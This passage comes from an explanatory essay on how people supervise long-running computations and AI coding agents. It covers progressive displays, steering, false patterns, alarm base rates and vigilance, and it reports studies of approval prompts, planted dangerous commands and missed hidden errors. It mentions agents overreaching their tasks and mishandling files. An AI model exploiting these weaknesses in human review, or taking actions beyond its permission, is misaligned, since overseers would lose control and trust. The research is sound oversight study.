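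This assumes that the merchant model uses only the payments. If it also used the customer scores, each of the customer's five affected payments could change the scores of five payments at its merchant, so up to 25 payments would need a new verdict. An average of all payments since January would have no such limit, because an error in one payment affects every later value. A developer who wants to keep corrections manageable therefore has a reason to prefer operators that depend only on recent inputs.

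A scheduler that applies changes faster can reduce reprocessing, but only up to a point. In another of their experiments, Wang and colleagues changed the data format every 50 seconds and assumed that a developer noticed each change 20 seconds later and updated the fraud model. After 300 seconds, the job had produced 302,000 invalid results with no updates, 176,000 with barriers and 67,000 with Fries. Since Fries can update a single operator almost instantly, most of the remaining 67,000 presumably come from the assumed 20-second delay, and a real developer might well take longer to notice.

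When an analysis has separate stages, saved results can limit the work in the same way. Elfaramawy's *Interactive Workflows for Exploratory Data Analysis* describes a genetics workflow that assembles pieces of DNA, merges them, aligns them and finds their positions in the genome. A scientist who dislikes the alignment can repeat that stage and the one after it but keep the results of the first two.

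Elfaramawy's prototype uses Snakemake, a workflow program that can't alter a job after it has started. To go back, the prototype aborts the job and starts another, creating and deleting files to control which stages run. This is a restart from saved results, like restarting k-means from its old centres. The workflow also waits for the scientist at set points, so she is in the loop. Elfaramawy reports no timings, so it isn't clear how much time the method saves.

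None of these methods can undo what the company has already done with a result. If it has sent the 36,000 doubtful payments, new verdicts won't bring the money back. The company could instead hold payments close to the limit for half an hour before sending them. In the example, the analyst's correction at 10:20 would then have arrived before any of the doubtful payments went out.

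## What the supervisor sees while the process runs

A person can correct only what they understand. The fraud analyst could lower the payment limit because she had recognised what the fraudsters were doing. If the display had shown only "running", she would have had no reason to lower the limit, however quickly the system could apply the change.

A more useful display shows how much of the job is done, what the answer would be if the job stopped now, and how much that answer may still change. The three usually improve together, so a supervisor can easily mistake one for another.

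### A running average

Suppose a ten-hour job works out what each of a million customers spent last year and shows the average so far. It takes the customers in random order. Their spending has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies) of 50 euros. After n of the N customers, the margin of a 95 percent confidence interval around the running average is about

1.96 × 50/√n × √(1 − n/N) euros.

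If the analyst looks once, at a time she chose beforehand, an interval of this width contains the final average about 95% of the time. Because of the square root of n, halving the margin takes roughly four times as many customers. The last factor falls to zero as the job ends, because nothing is left to estimate.

| Time | Customers processed | Progress | Running average | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
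| 4 seconds | 100 | 0.01% | €68.10 | ±€9.80 |
| 6 minutes | 10,000 | 1% | €62.70 | ±€0.98 |
| 2.5 hours | 250,000 | 25% | €62.31 | ±€0.17 |
| 10 hours | 1,000,000 | 100% | €62.40 | none |

After six minutes the progress bar has barely moved, but the average is already within about a euro of its final value. If she only needs to know whether customers spend more than 50 euros, she can stop the job there. The progress bar alone would make it seem far too early to judge, and the average alone would give her no reason to trust €62.70 more than €68.10.

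The margin of error is valid only if the job processes customers in random order. If it starts with the oldest accounts, the first 10,000 customers may spend differently from the rest, and the formula doesn't account for that. In a data stream, nobody can shuffle records before they arrive, so the margin doesn't apply to next month's customers.

K-means has no equally simple formula for how far the centres may still move. A display can show how much they moved in recent rounds, but a stable result isn't necessarily correct, as the earlier six-point example showed.

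### Looking too often

The 95 percent applies to a single look, but a supervisor looks repeatedly. Suppose the shop shows a new website design to a random half of its customers, and the design has no effect on spending. The job draws a 95 percent interval around the difference in spending between the two halves and redraws it at regular steps as more data come in. The analyst stops the job as soon as the interval excludes zero, because the design then seems to raise or lower spending.

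| Number of looks | Chance of stopping on a false pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

If each look tested entirely new data at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive in ten looks would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The actual figure is lower because each look includes all the data from earlier looks. On a stream that never ends, the chance keeps rising towards 100 percent.

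A false pattern that appears early also looks large. At the first of ten looks, the margin of error is about three times as wide as at the last (√10 ≈ 3.2), so a difference must be about three times as large for its interval to exclude zero. An analyst who stops on such a pattern will report a strong effect where there is none.

Watching many comparisons has a similar effect. With twenty independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear to show a difference, even if she checks each only once.

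If the supervisor decides in advance to look ten times, she can bring the overall chance of error back to 5 percent by making every interval about 30 percent wider. She can also treat an early pattern as a guess, let the job continue, and test the guess once on the customers it processes afterwards. This takes some time but needs no special statistics, and it would work well for a supervisor who can't say in advance how often she will look.

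### Partial results or a loading animation

The main argument for showing partial results is that they help keep people's attention. Fekete, Fisher and Sedlmair (2024), in *Progressive Data Analysis*, report that people change how they query data when a response takes half a second, and that after five or ten seconds they lose attention or abandon the task.

Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues (2017), in *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis*, tested whether partial results help. They recruited 24 students, most of them halfway through a data science course, and gave them data on cars, wines and the US census, with 10,000 records in each set. The students built bar charts and similar plots, and could select part of one chart to highlight the same records in the others. Each student used all three of these displays, one per data set, for up to 12 minutes:

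- The blocking display showed a loading animation until the full result was ready.
- The progressive display showed a rough chart almost at once and updated it until all the data were in, ten charts in total, with 95 percent intervals or margins of error.
- The instantaneous display showed the full result in about 0.13 seconds.

The full result took 6 seconds for half the students and 12 for the others, in both the blocking and the progressive display. The students said aloud whatever they found interesting, and the researchers counted these remarks as insights. A typical insight was that France produces more wines than the US.

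| | Blocking | Progressive | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights per minute | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| Share of all possible charts viewed, per minute | 0.85% | 1.31% | 1.55% |
| Highlighting selections per minute | 1.19 | 2.11 | 4.64 |
| Requests that ran to the full result | 56% | 46% | 100% |

Students averaged about 16 insights per 12 minutes with the progressive display and 13 with the blocking display. The progressive and instantaneous displays differed significantly only in the number of highlighting selections. Students waited equally long for a complete chart with the blocking and progressive displays, so the benefit must have come from seeing partial charts during the wait.

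Zgraggen and colleagues didn't score accuracy, so we don't know whether the additional insights were true. An analyst who reported every early impression would have scored well on insights per minute. With the progressive display, the students moved on before the final result more than half the time. A viewer who sees ten versions of a chart also has ten chances to see a false pattern. Some students were careful. One waited because an error bar covered the whole graph, and others waited for several updates.

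A few students liked the blocking display. One felt more confident in a result based on plenty of data, and another used the delay to think. That student also suspected that waiting narrows the search, because people come up with ideas while they wait and then check only those.

A 12-second delay is very different from a ten-hour job. The students also had no fault to find, and they could change the computation only by replacing one request with another. The study therefore gives good evidence that partial results keep people active during short waits, but very little evidence about whether such results help a supervisor correct a long process.

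### Deciding before the end

*Steering the Craft* (Badam, Elmqvist and Fekete, 2017) comes closer to supervision. It presents InsightsFeed, a tool that analyses tweets in small batches and shows the results in four views: a list of tweets, a chart of positive and negative sentiment, a ranking of the most active users, and a map that places similar tweets close together. The map uses k-means to divide the tweets into regions and labels each region with its most important words.

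Each view has its own progress bar and, above it, a line showing the quality of the result so far. Users can pause a view, drag a marker back to replay earlier states, and change settings such as the number of regions. A changed setting applies from the next batch.

Much of the design is meant to make a constantly changing display easier to read. When a bar reaches the top of its chart, the scale doubles, so it doesn't have to shift with every batch. New tweets appear on a grey background. When a user selects part of the map, the display freezes while the computation continues, and the user decides when to update it.

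Ten people with experience of data visualisation answered five questions about a set of tweets from Hillary Clinton's account and five about a set from Donald Trump's. Each set had about 2,900 tweets. Each person used InsightsFeed for one set and a version with instant final results for the other. All ten answered every question correctly with instant results, and eight did so with InsightsFeed.

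The other two wrongly named some words as frequent. They had given their final answers about halfway through, when the quality line had nearly levelled off, and chose not to revise them. This again confuses stability with accuracy, and the quality line may have encouraged the mistake. For the tweet list, for example, the line is based on how many new keywords each batch adds. It levels off when few new words appear, even though the ranking of words may still change.

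Most participants used the quality line to judge how confident to be in their answers. Four relied more on replaying earlier states to see what had changed. These four took longer to give early answers but were generally more confident in them. Participants first named the most common sentiment after 10 to 20 percent of the data, but said they weren't sure. They became confident after 40 percent for the simple charts and 60 percent for the map.

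Participants took 13 minutes 48 seconds on average with InsightsFeed and 7 minutes 27 seconds with instant results. The longer time with InsightsFeed is unsurprising, since some of the data hadn't been processed when participants began. Badam and colleagues didn't test a version that made people wait for the final result, so we can't tell from the study how much time the partial results saved.

Seven of the ten participants changed settings during the run, mostly the number of regions (the k in k-means). Four lowered it early on, because having many regions produced unimportant labels when the map held only a few hundred tweets. Some raised it later to see finer detail without having to select tweets. Nobody used it to repair a faulty result. They were adjusting the display to suit the question, which is much easier than noticing that two groups have merged by mistake.

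One participant wanted labels to stay on the map after they had lost their importance, so she could remember what each region had been about. Badam and colleagues recommend such "anchors" for any complex display that keeps changing. An analyst who has looked away from a clustering job for half an hour would probably need them even more.

### Steering towards one part of the data

A supervisor who sees something interesting in an unfinished plot may want the job to process that part first. This is difficult if the job has to compute where each record belongs on the plot, because it can't identify which unprocessed records will land in the area she has marked.

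Hogräfer, Angelini and colleagues (2022), in *Steering-by-example for Progressive Visual Analytics*, let the program learn this from the records already on the plot:

1. The user draws a box around an interesting area.
2. The program labels the records it plots as inside or outside the box until it has enough examples from inside.
3. It trains a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules about the records' properties, to tell the two kinds apart.
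4. It turns the rules into a database query and processes the matching records first.
5. When no matching records remain, it goes back to random order.

They tested the method on 25,922 Airbnb listings in Paris, plotted by walking distance from a chosen place and by price compared with the neighbours. In 1,080 automated runs, typically 77 percent of the records the program fetched landed in the box, compared with 8 percent when it fetched them in random order. By the time the steering ended, the program had typically found 84 percent of the records that belonged in the box, compared with 18 percent in random order. Twenty examples were enough to train the tree well, and training took milliseconds. The method performed worse on a plot that combined many properties into each position, where about 45 percent of the fetched records landed in the box.

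Only five people tried the system, all of them visual analytics researchers from the developers' own departments. All five steered the job towards suitable flats and found the steering helpful, though one thought it might not help someone exploring without a clear goal. Without a comparison group, this is only encouraging feedback.

Steering also distorts what the supervisor sees. Hogräfer and colleagues plotted trip length against tip size for a data set of 112 million New York taxi trips, and steered the process by marking one area of the plot. Of the first 380,000 or so trips plotted, about 280,000 were in that area, compared with only 5,000 in a random sample of about 400,000. Someone who saw only the steered plot would conclude that nearly three quarters of all trips belonged in the area, when the true share was close to 1 percent.

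The confidence interval in the running average has the same weakness, because it is calculated as if nobody chose which customers came first. The developers' demonstration program runs an unsteered job alongside the steered one, and colours the background of the plot to show where the steered sample has more or fewer records than a random one. A supervisor might keep a small part of the processing in random order and take all averages and shares from that part.

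### Suggestions from the software

If a person can steer a job, the software can also suggest where to steer it. In *Coupling Guidance and Progressiveness in Visual Analytics* (2025), Pérez-Messina, Angelini and colleagues consider how strong this guidance should be while the results are incomplete. They match three strengths of guidance to three stages of a job and call guidance "ripe" when the results are good enough to support it.

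| Guidance | What the software does | When it is ripe |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | Highlights places that may be interesting | Early, while estimates are rough and change quickly |
| Directing | Offers a list of options | Later, when clearer patterns emerge |
| Prescribing | Makes the choice itself | Near the end, when further changes are negligible |

The order makes sense because of the problem of repeated looking. Software that scans every partial result for patterns makes far more comparisons than a person could, and many of the patterns it finds early will be false. A faint highlight does little harm if it is wrong, but a wrong choice that the software has already carried out may send the rest of the job in the wrong direction.

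How much a supervisor can do with partial results also depends on her goal. She can start exploring the data at once, but to find a particular customer she may have to wait until the job reaches that record. If she knows which part of the data contains the record, she can steer the job there.

Pérez-Messina and colleagues apply this to DoRIAH, a system some of them built earlier to help experts choose old aerial photographs to search for unexploded bombs. DoRIAH adds one photograph at a time to a proposed selection. If an expert rejects one, it goes back a step and continues, taking the rejection into account. The experts must therefore follow the growing selection while judging individual photographs, which the researchers think may overwhelm them. They suggest that DoRIAH should at first only highlight promising photographs, then offer a list of candidates, and finally propose a full selection.

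They also see reasons to depart from the scheme. Strong suggestions early can draw a user's attention to data she would have overlooked, but she may stop trusting the system if they turn out to be wrong. Weak suggestions late in the job let her explore freely but may not give a beginner enough help. All this is reasoning from two case studies, and the researchers haven't tested the new version of DoRIAH with users and say experiments are still needed.

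### Finding only what one expects

Graham and colleagues cite the warning that people who steer an analysis may find only what they expect. It comes from Miettinen's *Interactive Data Mining Considered Harmful (If Done Wrong)*, a short opinion piece he presented at IDEA (2014), a workshop on interactive data analysis, to start a discussion.

This could happen in the average-spending job, which processes 100,000 customers an hour. Suppose the analyst expects something interesting among the 100,000 customers in one region and steers the job there. A surprising pattern exists outside that region, and it becomes visible once the job has processed 50,000 customers from there.

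| Processing | Her region is complete after | The surprise is visible after |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | nearly 10 hours | 33 minutes |
| Her region first | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Half for her region, half for the rest | 2 hours | 1 hour |

If the supervisor steers all the work to her chosen region and stops when that region is complete, she never sees the surprise outside it. Nothing on the screen will look wrong, and the result will support her choice of region. If she splits the work between her region and the rest, she gets her answer an hour later but sees the surprise first.

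One reply is that expectations often reflect knowledge, as they did for the analyst who split the merged groups. *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* (2025) makes the related argument that research on displays has taken a limited view of how people decide under uncertainty, and may be missing how well their decisions adapt to the situation. This is a fair warning against treating every expectation as a bias, but it doesn't help an analyst whose knowledge is out of date.

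Guidance is another possible answer, since software can highlight parts of the data that the user has ignored. But somebody has to define what counts as interesting, so the designer's expectations, as well as the user's, may limit the search.

Some evidence suggests that people also notice things they weren't looking for. Three of the ten people who used InsightsFeed made chance discoveries. One was searching for tweets about "rights" and saw the words "gun", "women" and "equal" appear beside it at different times, which led her to explore those regions too. Zgraggen and colleagues scored how original each insight was by counting how many times participants reported it, and found no detectable difference between types of display. Their students weren't steering a computation, though, so this only suggests that seeing partial results doesn't by itself lead everyone to the same findings.

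The closest test concerns control bias, the distortion that steering causes. According to Hogräfer and colleagues, Procopio and colleagues found in 2021 that this bias usually didn't affect people's performance but did make them more certain of their conclusions. Hogräfer and colleagues find this fairly reassuring. It seems less reassuring to me for a supervisor, because someone who is more certain without being more accurate has less reason to keep looking.

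None of these studies directly tested Miettinen's objection. A researcher could do so by hiding a surprising pattern outside the area where participants expect one, letting half of them steer the job, and comparing how many in each group find it.

### Correcting a model's concepts

An analyst can interpret the centres of a clustering job because they are averages of customer records. The internal state of a neural network is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so she can't tell what to correct by looking at it.

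A concept bottleneck model makes part of that state readable. It first predicts concepts that people understand, then bases its final prediction on those concepts alone. A person who sees that a concept was predicted wrongly can overwrite it, and the model recalculates the final prediction.

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to sort chest X-rays by urgency. It estimates two concepts between 0 and 1, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, and combines them:

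urgency = 0.1 + 0.6 × fluid + 0.2 × enlarged heart.

For one patient, the model mistakes a fold in the gown for fluid. It estimates 0.9 for fluid and 0.1 for the heart, which gives an urgency of 0.66. A radiologist spots the mistake from her knowledge of X-rays, without needing to know anything about the network. She sets fluid to 0, and the urgency falls to 0.12.

Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a measure of how much such corrections help, which they call intervenability. (Herrmann uses the same word for a property of interfaces.) It is the average of

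error before the correction − error after the correction.

In the example, the patient wasn't urgent, so the correct value was 0. The correction reduces the squared error from 0.44 to 0.01, a gain of 0.42 when calculated from the unrounded errors.

A correction can also do harm. Suppose a second patient is urgent because of a broken rib, which neither concept covers. The model estimates 0.7 for fluid and wrongly gives 0.9 for the heart, so it predicts an urgency of 0.70. When the radiologist correctly sets the heart to 0, the urgency drops to 0.52 and the squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.23, because the wrong heart estimate had brought the prediction closer to the true urgency. Over the two patients, the average gain is 0.14.

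Graham and colleagues' interruptibility index covers only the downside of a change, while this measure covers the benefit. A low value on this measure doesn't necessarily mean that the controls are poor, because a model that is nearly always right has little to gain from corrections.

Laguna and colleagues also extended concept corrections to ordinary neural networks. They train a small additional model, a probe, to predict the concepts from the network's internal state. When a person changes a concept, the method searches for a state close to the original one from which the probe predicts the new value, and the network continues from there. In their experiments, training the networks further made these corrections more effective, and on chest X-rays the retrained networks benefited more from corrections than concept bottleneck models did.

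Tests of this kind usually take the corrected values from the data set's own labels, but a radiologist has to find the wrong values herself, among many X-rays and perhaps dozens of concepts. If she catches 30% of them and makes no mistakes, she gets roughly 30% of the measured gain.

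## Noticing that something needs intervention

The radiologist has to pick out a few wrong values among many correct ones, and most supervisors face the same task with plots, payments or commands. Signal detection theory describes how well people do this and what kinds of error they make. Radar researchers did much of the early work on the theory, because a radar operator has to decide whether a faint mark on the screen is an aircraft or noise.

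### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each time a supervisor decides whether to intervene, there are four possible outcomes.

| | She intervenes | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fault | Hit | Miss |
| There is no fault | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A supervisor could avoid every miss by always intervening, so the share of faults she catches is not very informative without the share of healthy events she wrongly stops. Signal detection theory explains both rates in terms of her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell faults from healthy events, and her threshold, which is how suspicious something must look before she intervenes.

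Suppose the analyst scores each progress plot for how strange it looks. Plots of healthy jobs average 0 and plots of faulty jobs average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2 here.

| She intervenes above a score of | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
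| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% |

All four rows describe the same eyesight and the same knowledge of clustering. A researcher can recover d′ from any of them with the formula

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. For the second row, this is 1 − (−1) = 2.

The best threshold depends on how common faults are and how much each kind of error costs. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, note that experimenters usually shift people's thresholds by changing one or the other. In the example, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

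d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(healthy jobs per faulty job × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If one job in 1,000 is faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for intervening is about 4.5, and the analyst catches less than 1 percent of faults. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 2.2 and she catches 44 percent. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1 and she catches 84 percent.

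A supervisor who misses most rare faults may still be paying full attention. She may also be weighing the wrong consequences. If she has to explain every needless stop to her manager while somebody else deals with the missed faults, her threshold for stopping the system will be higher than is best for the company.

### When most alarms are false

An automatic alarm can take over much of the watching, but rare faults cause trouble for alarms too. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an alarm catches 99 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other payments. In a day with 100,000 payments, it would flag 99 frauds and 999 legitimate payments.

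| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 percent, flag actual fraud. The system correctly classifies 99 percent of both fraudulent and legitimate payments, but there are so many legitimate payments that the 1 percent it wrongly flags outnumber all the frauds by about ten to one.

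If each alarm takes five minutes to check, a day's alarms take over 91 hours. An analyst working eight hours can check 96 of them and will find eight or nine frauds. So although the alarm flags 99 percent of frauds, the alarm and a diligent analyst together catch less than 9 percent.

She will probably also become less willing to respond. The chance that ten alarms in a row are all false is 39 percent, and for twenty it is 15 percent, so she will often go an hour or more without finding anything. Ignoring the alarm can be sensible. If a check costs €5 of her time and stopping a fraud saves €40, the average check saves €3.60 and isn't worth making. If stopping a fraud saves €400, the average check saves €36 and is worth making, but the false alarms feel the same to her.

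Catching the last 1 percent of frauds would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false-flag rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to about half. A second automatic check with the same error rates, applied only to flagged payments, would raise it to 91 percent if the two checks made their errors independently. That independence is doubtful, because two programs that read the same payment data will often wrongly flag the same unusual customer.

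### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. He built a large clock face whose pointer jumped forward about once a second and occasionally, at irregular intervals, made a double jump. Participants usually watched it for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. Their performance fell noticeably within the first half hour.

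Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. Since the early 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to ask whether watchers lose sensitivity, raise their threshold for reporting a target, or both. *Beyond detection rate* objects that many studies still report only the share of targets people detect, which can't show whether sensitivity or the threshold changed.

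The analyst's plots show why. Suppose her hit rate drops from 84 to 69 percent over an afternoon.

| | d′ | Threshold | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, if she has become more cautious | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Later, if she has become less sensitive | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% |

If the supervisor has become worse at telling the plots apart, she needs a break or a shorter shift. If she has become reluctant to act, perhaps because she has seen no faults for hours, a break may not help. Making false alarms less disruptive might help more, for instance with a pause button that delays the job by a few seconds.

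A person watching a ten-hour job has one advantage over Mackworth's participants, because two merged clusters stay on the screen until someone notices them, whereas a double jump was over in a moment. A destructive command from a coding agent is more like the double jump.

### Forgetting what a fault looks like

Pandey and colleagues studied people who label a stream of social media posts during a disaster so that a classifier can keep learning from their labels. They distinguish mistakes, which people make because they haven't yet learned a category, from slips, which people make even though they know the category. Someone may slip because a category hasn't come up for a while and doesn't come to mind.

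To test this, Pandey and colleagues paid online workers 15 cents to sort 20 tweets about a hurricane. Three were about people affected by the storm. In one order, these came at positions 4, 6 and 20, so the last one followed thirteen tweets of other kinds. In another, they came at regular intervals.

| Order | Responses | Error on the first | On the second | On the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 4, 6 and 20 | 44 | 32% | 18% | 48% |
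| Positions 9, 13 and 17 | 38 | 13% | 25% | 18% |

The rise after the long gap was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Tiredness is unlikely to explain it after 20 tweets, and workers who saw the tweets at regular intervals did much better at position 17 than the others did at position 20. Still, the last tweet in the first order was also the last in the task, and people may hurry at the end.

The researchers also had three graduate students label 800 tweets each. The students recognised a category less often the longer ago they had last seen it. This effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because there were few long gaps between appearances of a category and one student agreed poorly with the other two.

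Pandey and colleagues suggest frequently reminding people of rare categories. For a supervisor, that could mean seeing an example of a merged cluster before she looks at the plots. A later experiment with programmers, described below, suggests that the effect of such reminders may wear off quickly.

### Filtering the stream

MacroBase, an open-source system from Stanford, is designed to reduce how much a person has to look at. *Prioritizing Attention in Fast Data*, by Bailis, Gan and colleagues, argues that every result takes attention, so a system for fast streams should return a few general results instead of many specific ones. Operators of some leading applications had told MacroBase's developers that they used less than 6 percent of the data they collected.

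MacroBase works as follows:

1. The user chooses a measure to watch, such as power drain, and attributes that might explain it, such as device model and firmware version.
2. The system classifies each record as normal or abnormal on that measure.
3. It looks for attributes that are unusually common among the abnormal records.
4. It lists these explanations, with the highest risk ratio at the top.

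The risk ratio is the share of abnormal records among those with the attribute, divided by the share among those without it. Suppose 10,000 devices run firmware version 42 and 730 of them are slow, while 990 of the 990,000 other devices are slow. The shares are 7.3 and 0.1 percent, so the ratio is 73. Instead of 1,720 alarms, the engineer gets a one-line report that devices with version 42 are 73 times as likely to be slow as other devices.

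This changes the base-rate problem, because she now judges one pattern backed by hundreds of records. A single device might be slow for any reason, but 730 slow devices with the same firmware are hard to explain by chance. Bailis and colleagues report that MacroBase found a faulty firmware release this way while a manufacturer was still installing it, as well as a battery problem in one rare phone model.

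The filter can miss isolated events, such as one fraudster stealing one large payment, because there is no group to find. Tiny groups can also have very high ratios. If a firmware version runs on two devices and both are slow, its ratio is in the hundreds, so a list like this also needs a minimum group size. A system that compares thousands of combinations of attributes will also find some false patterns, as will a person who watches many charts at once. Bailis and colleagues describe successful uses at several companies but didn't test whether engineers notice more faults with MacroBase than without it.

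### Approving every step

A designer can keep a person in the loop instead of relying on someone to notice a fault. Many coding agents require the developer's approval before they run a command or change a file.

A supervisor who has the chance to intervene may not take it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the test changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

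Anthropic published these figures to support a product change that replaced most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review is weak. The testers worked in a mock environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The rate for developers working on their own projects could well be higher than 13.6 percent, but it would have to be several times higher before approval prompts offered much protection.

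The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like a vigilance decrement, but it could have another cause. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether the later testers had lost sensitivity or raised their threshold for refusing.

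Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. On its own, this is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects to nothing else will approve 99.9 percent. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer was known.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than commands, but plans also contain more to disagree with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of those about how to do it. A developer with firm views on what she wants but few on which command should achieve it will reject many plans but few commands, however closely she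 reads both. Plans are also a good place to ask for her attention because a single decision covers many later steps.

### Why people approve what they shouldn't

Some prompts leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains. If harmless and harmful commands look the same, the reviewer's sensitivity is zero however hard she concentrates.

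Developers who are careful in general still seem to approve some agent actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 percent, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 percent) than those who didn't (43 percent).

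That last result is odd. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users hear of more incidents and see more prompts. The developers reported their own habits, so some of the difference may come from how frankly they answered.

People could decide what an agent may do in advance, before they tire of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote rules for what an agent could always do, could never do, or had to ask about. Most of their 140 rules told the agent to ask, and only 26 settled the matter beforehand. The agent then took 148 actions beyond its task, 133 of which participants had approved when asked.

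For private data, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". In this experiment, "never" would have blocked every unwanted use of private data without blocking anything the task required. Some other categories contained both necessary and unwanted actions, so "never" would have blocked necessary actions too.

### Watching instead

Many developers supervise their agents over the loop. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 percent). Only 34 percent said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

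A developer watching an agent can catch a wrong direction more easily than a destructive command. A wrong direction persists for many steps and she knows what she asked for, while a destructive command may finish before she has read it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent operate websites on one half of a screen and explain its plan on the other. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the display changed so fast.

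Faults that leave no visible trace are hard to notice even with plenty of time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and in the last two contained an error that the checks didn't cover, such as a wrong result in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

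Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with usable results, or 39 percent. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she has missed something. Time spent was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the fixing.

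Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of the time without typing, 62 percent compared with 43 percent. They may have been reading or thinking. Their typing speed and amount of cursor movement didn't differ between the hidden errors they fixed and the ones they missed, so an employer couldn't have judged their supervision by how busy they looked.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently only briefly. When a task with a hidden error came directly after one with failed checks, participants caught the error in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues found this difference significant (p = 0.046), but the second group had only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants caught about as many hidden errors before seeing a failure as afterwards.

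None of these studies gave the same faults to people who approved each step and people who watched, so we don't know which group would catch more. The base rates suggest using approval for some actions and watching for the rest. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of which are dangerous. If the developer has to approve every action, only 0.2 percent of the prompts concern dangerous ones. If she is asked about only the 40 actions that delete files, send data or change a live system, and these include both dangerous ones, the share rises to 5 percent and she never reaches her fiftieth prompt. She can watch the other actions for signs that the agent has misunderstood her. This fails if a dangerous action falls outside the chosen types, such as running the setup script with unexpected contents.

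### What an interruption rate leaves out

As users gain experience with an agent, they seem to move from approving its actions towards watching it work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes over time. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping).

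Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that these users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four turns in a hundred.

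An interruption rate alone doesn't establish that experienced users supervise better, because it combines hits with false alarms and leaves out misses, as these invented figures show.

| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 100 | 100 |
| Turns with a serious fault | 5 | 15 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| Interruptions because of a fault | 4 | 6 |
| Share of faults caught | 80% | 40% |

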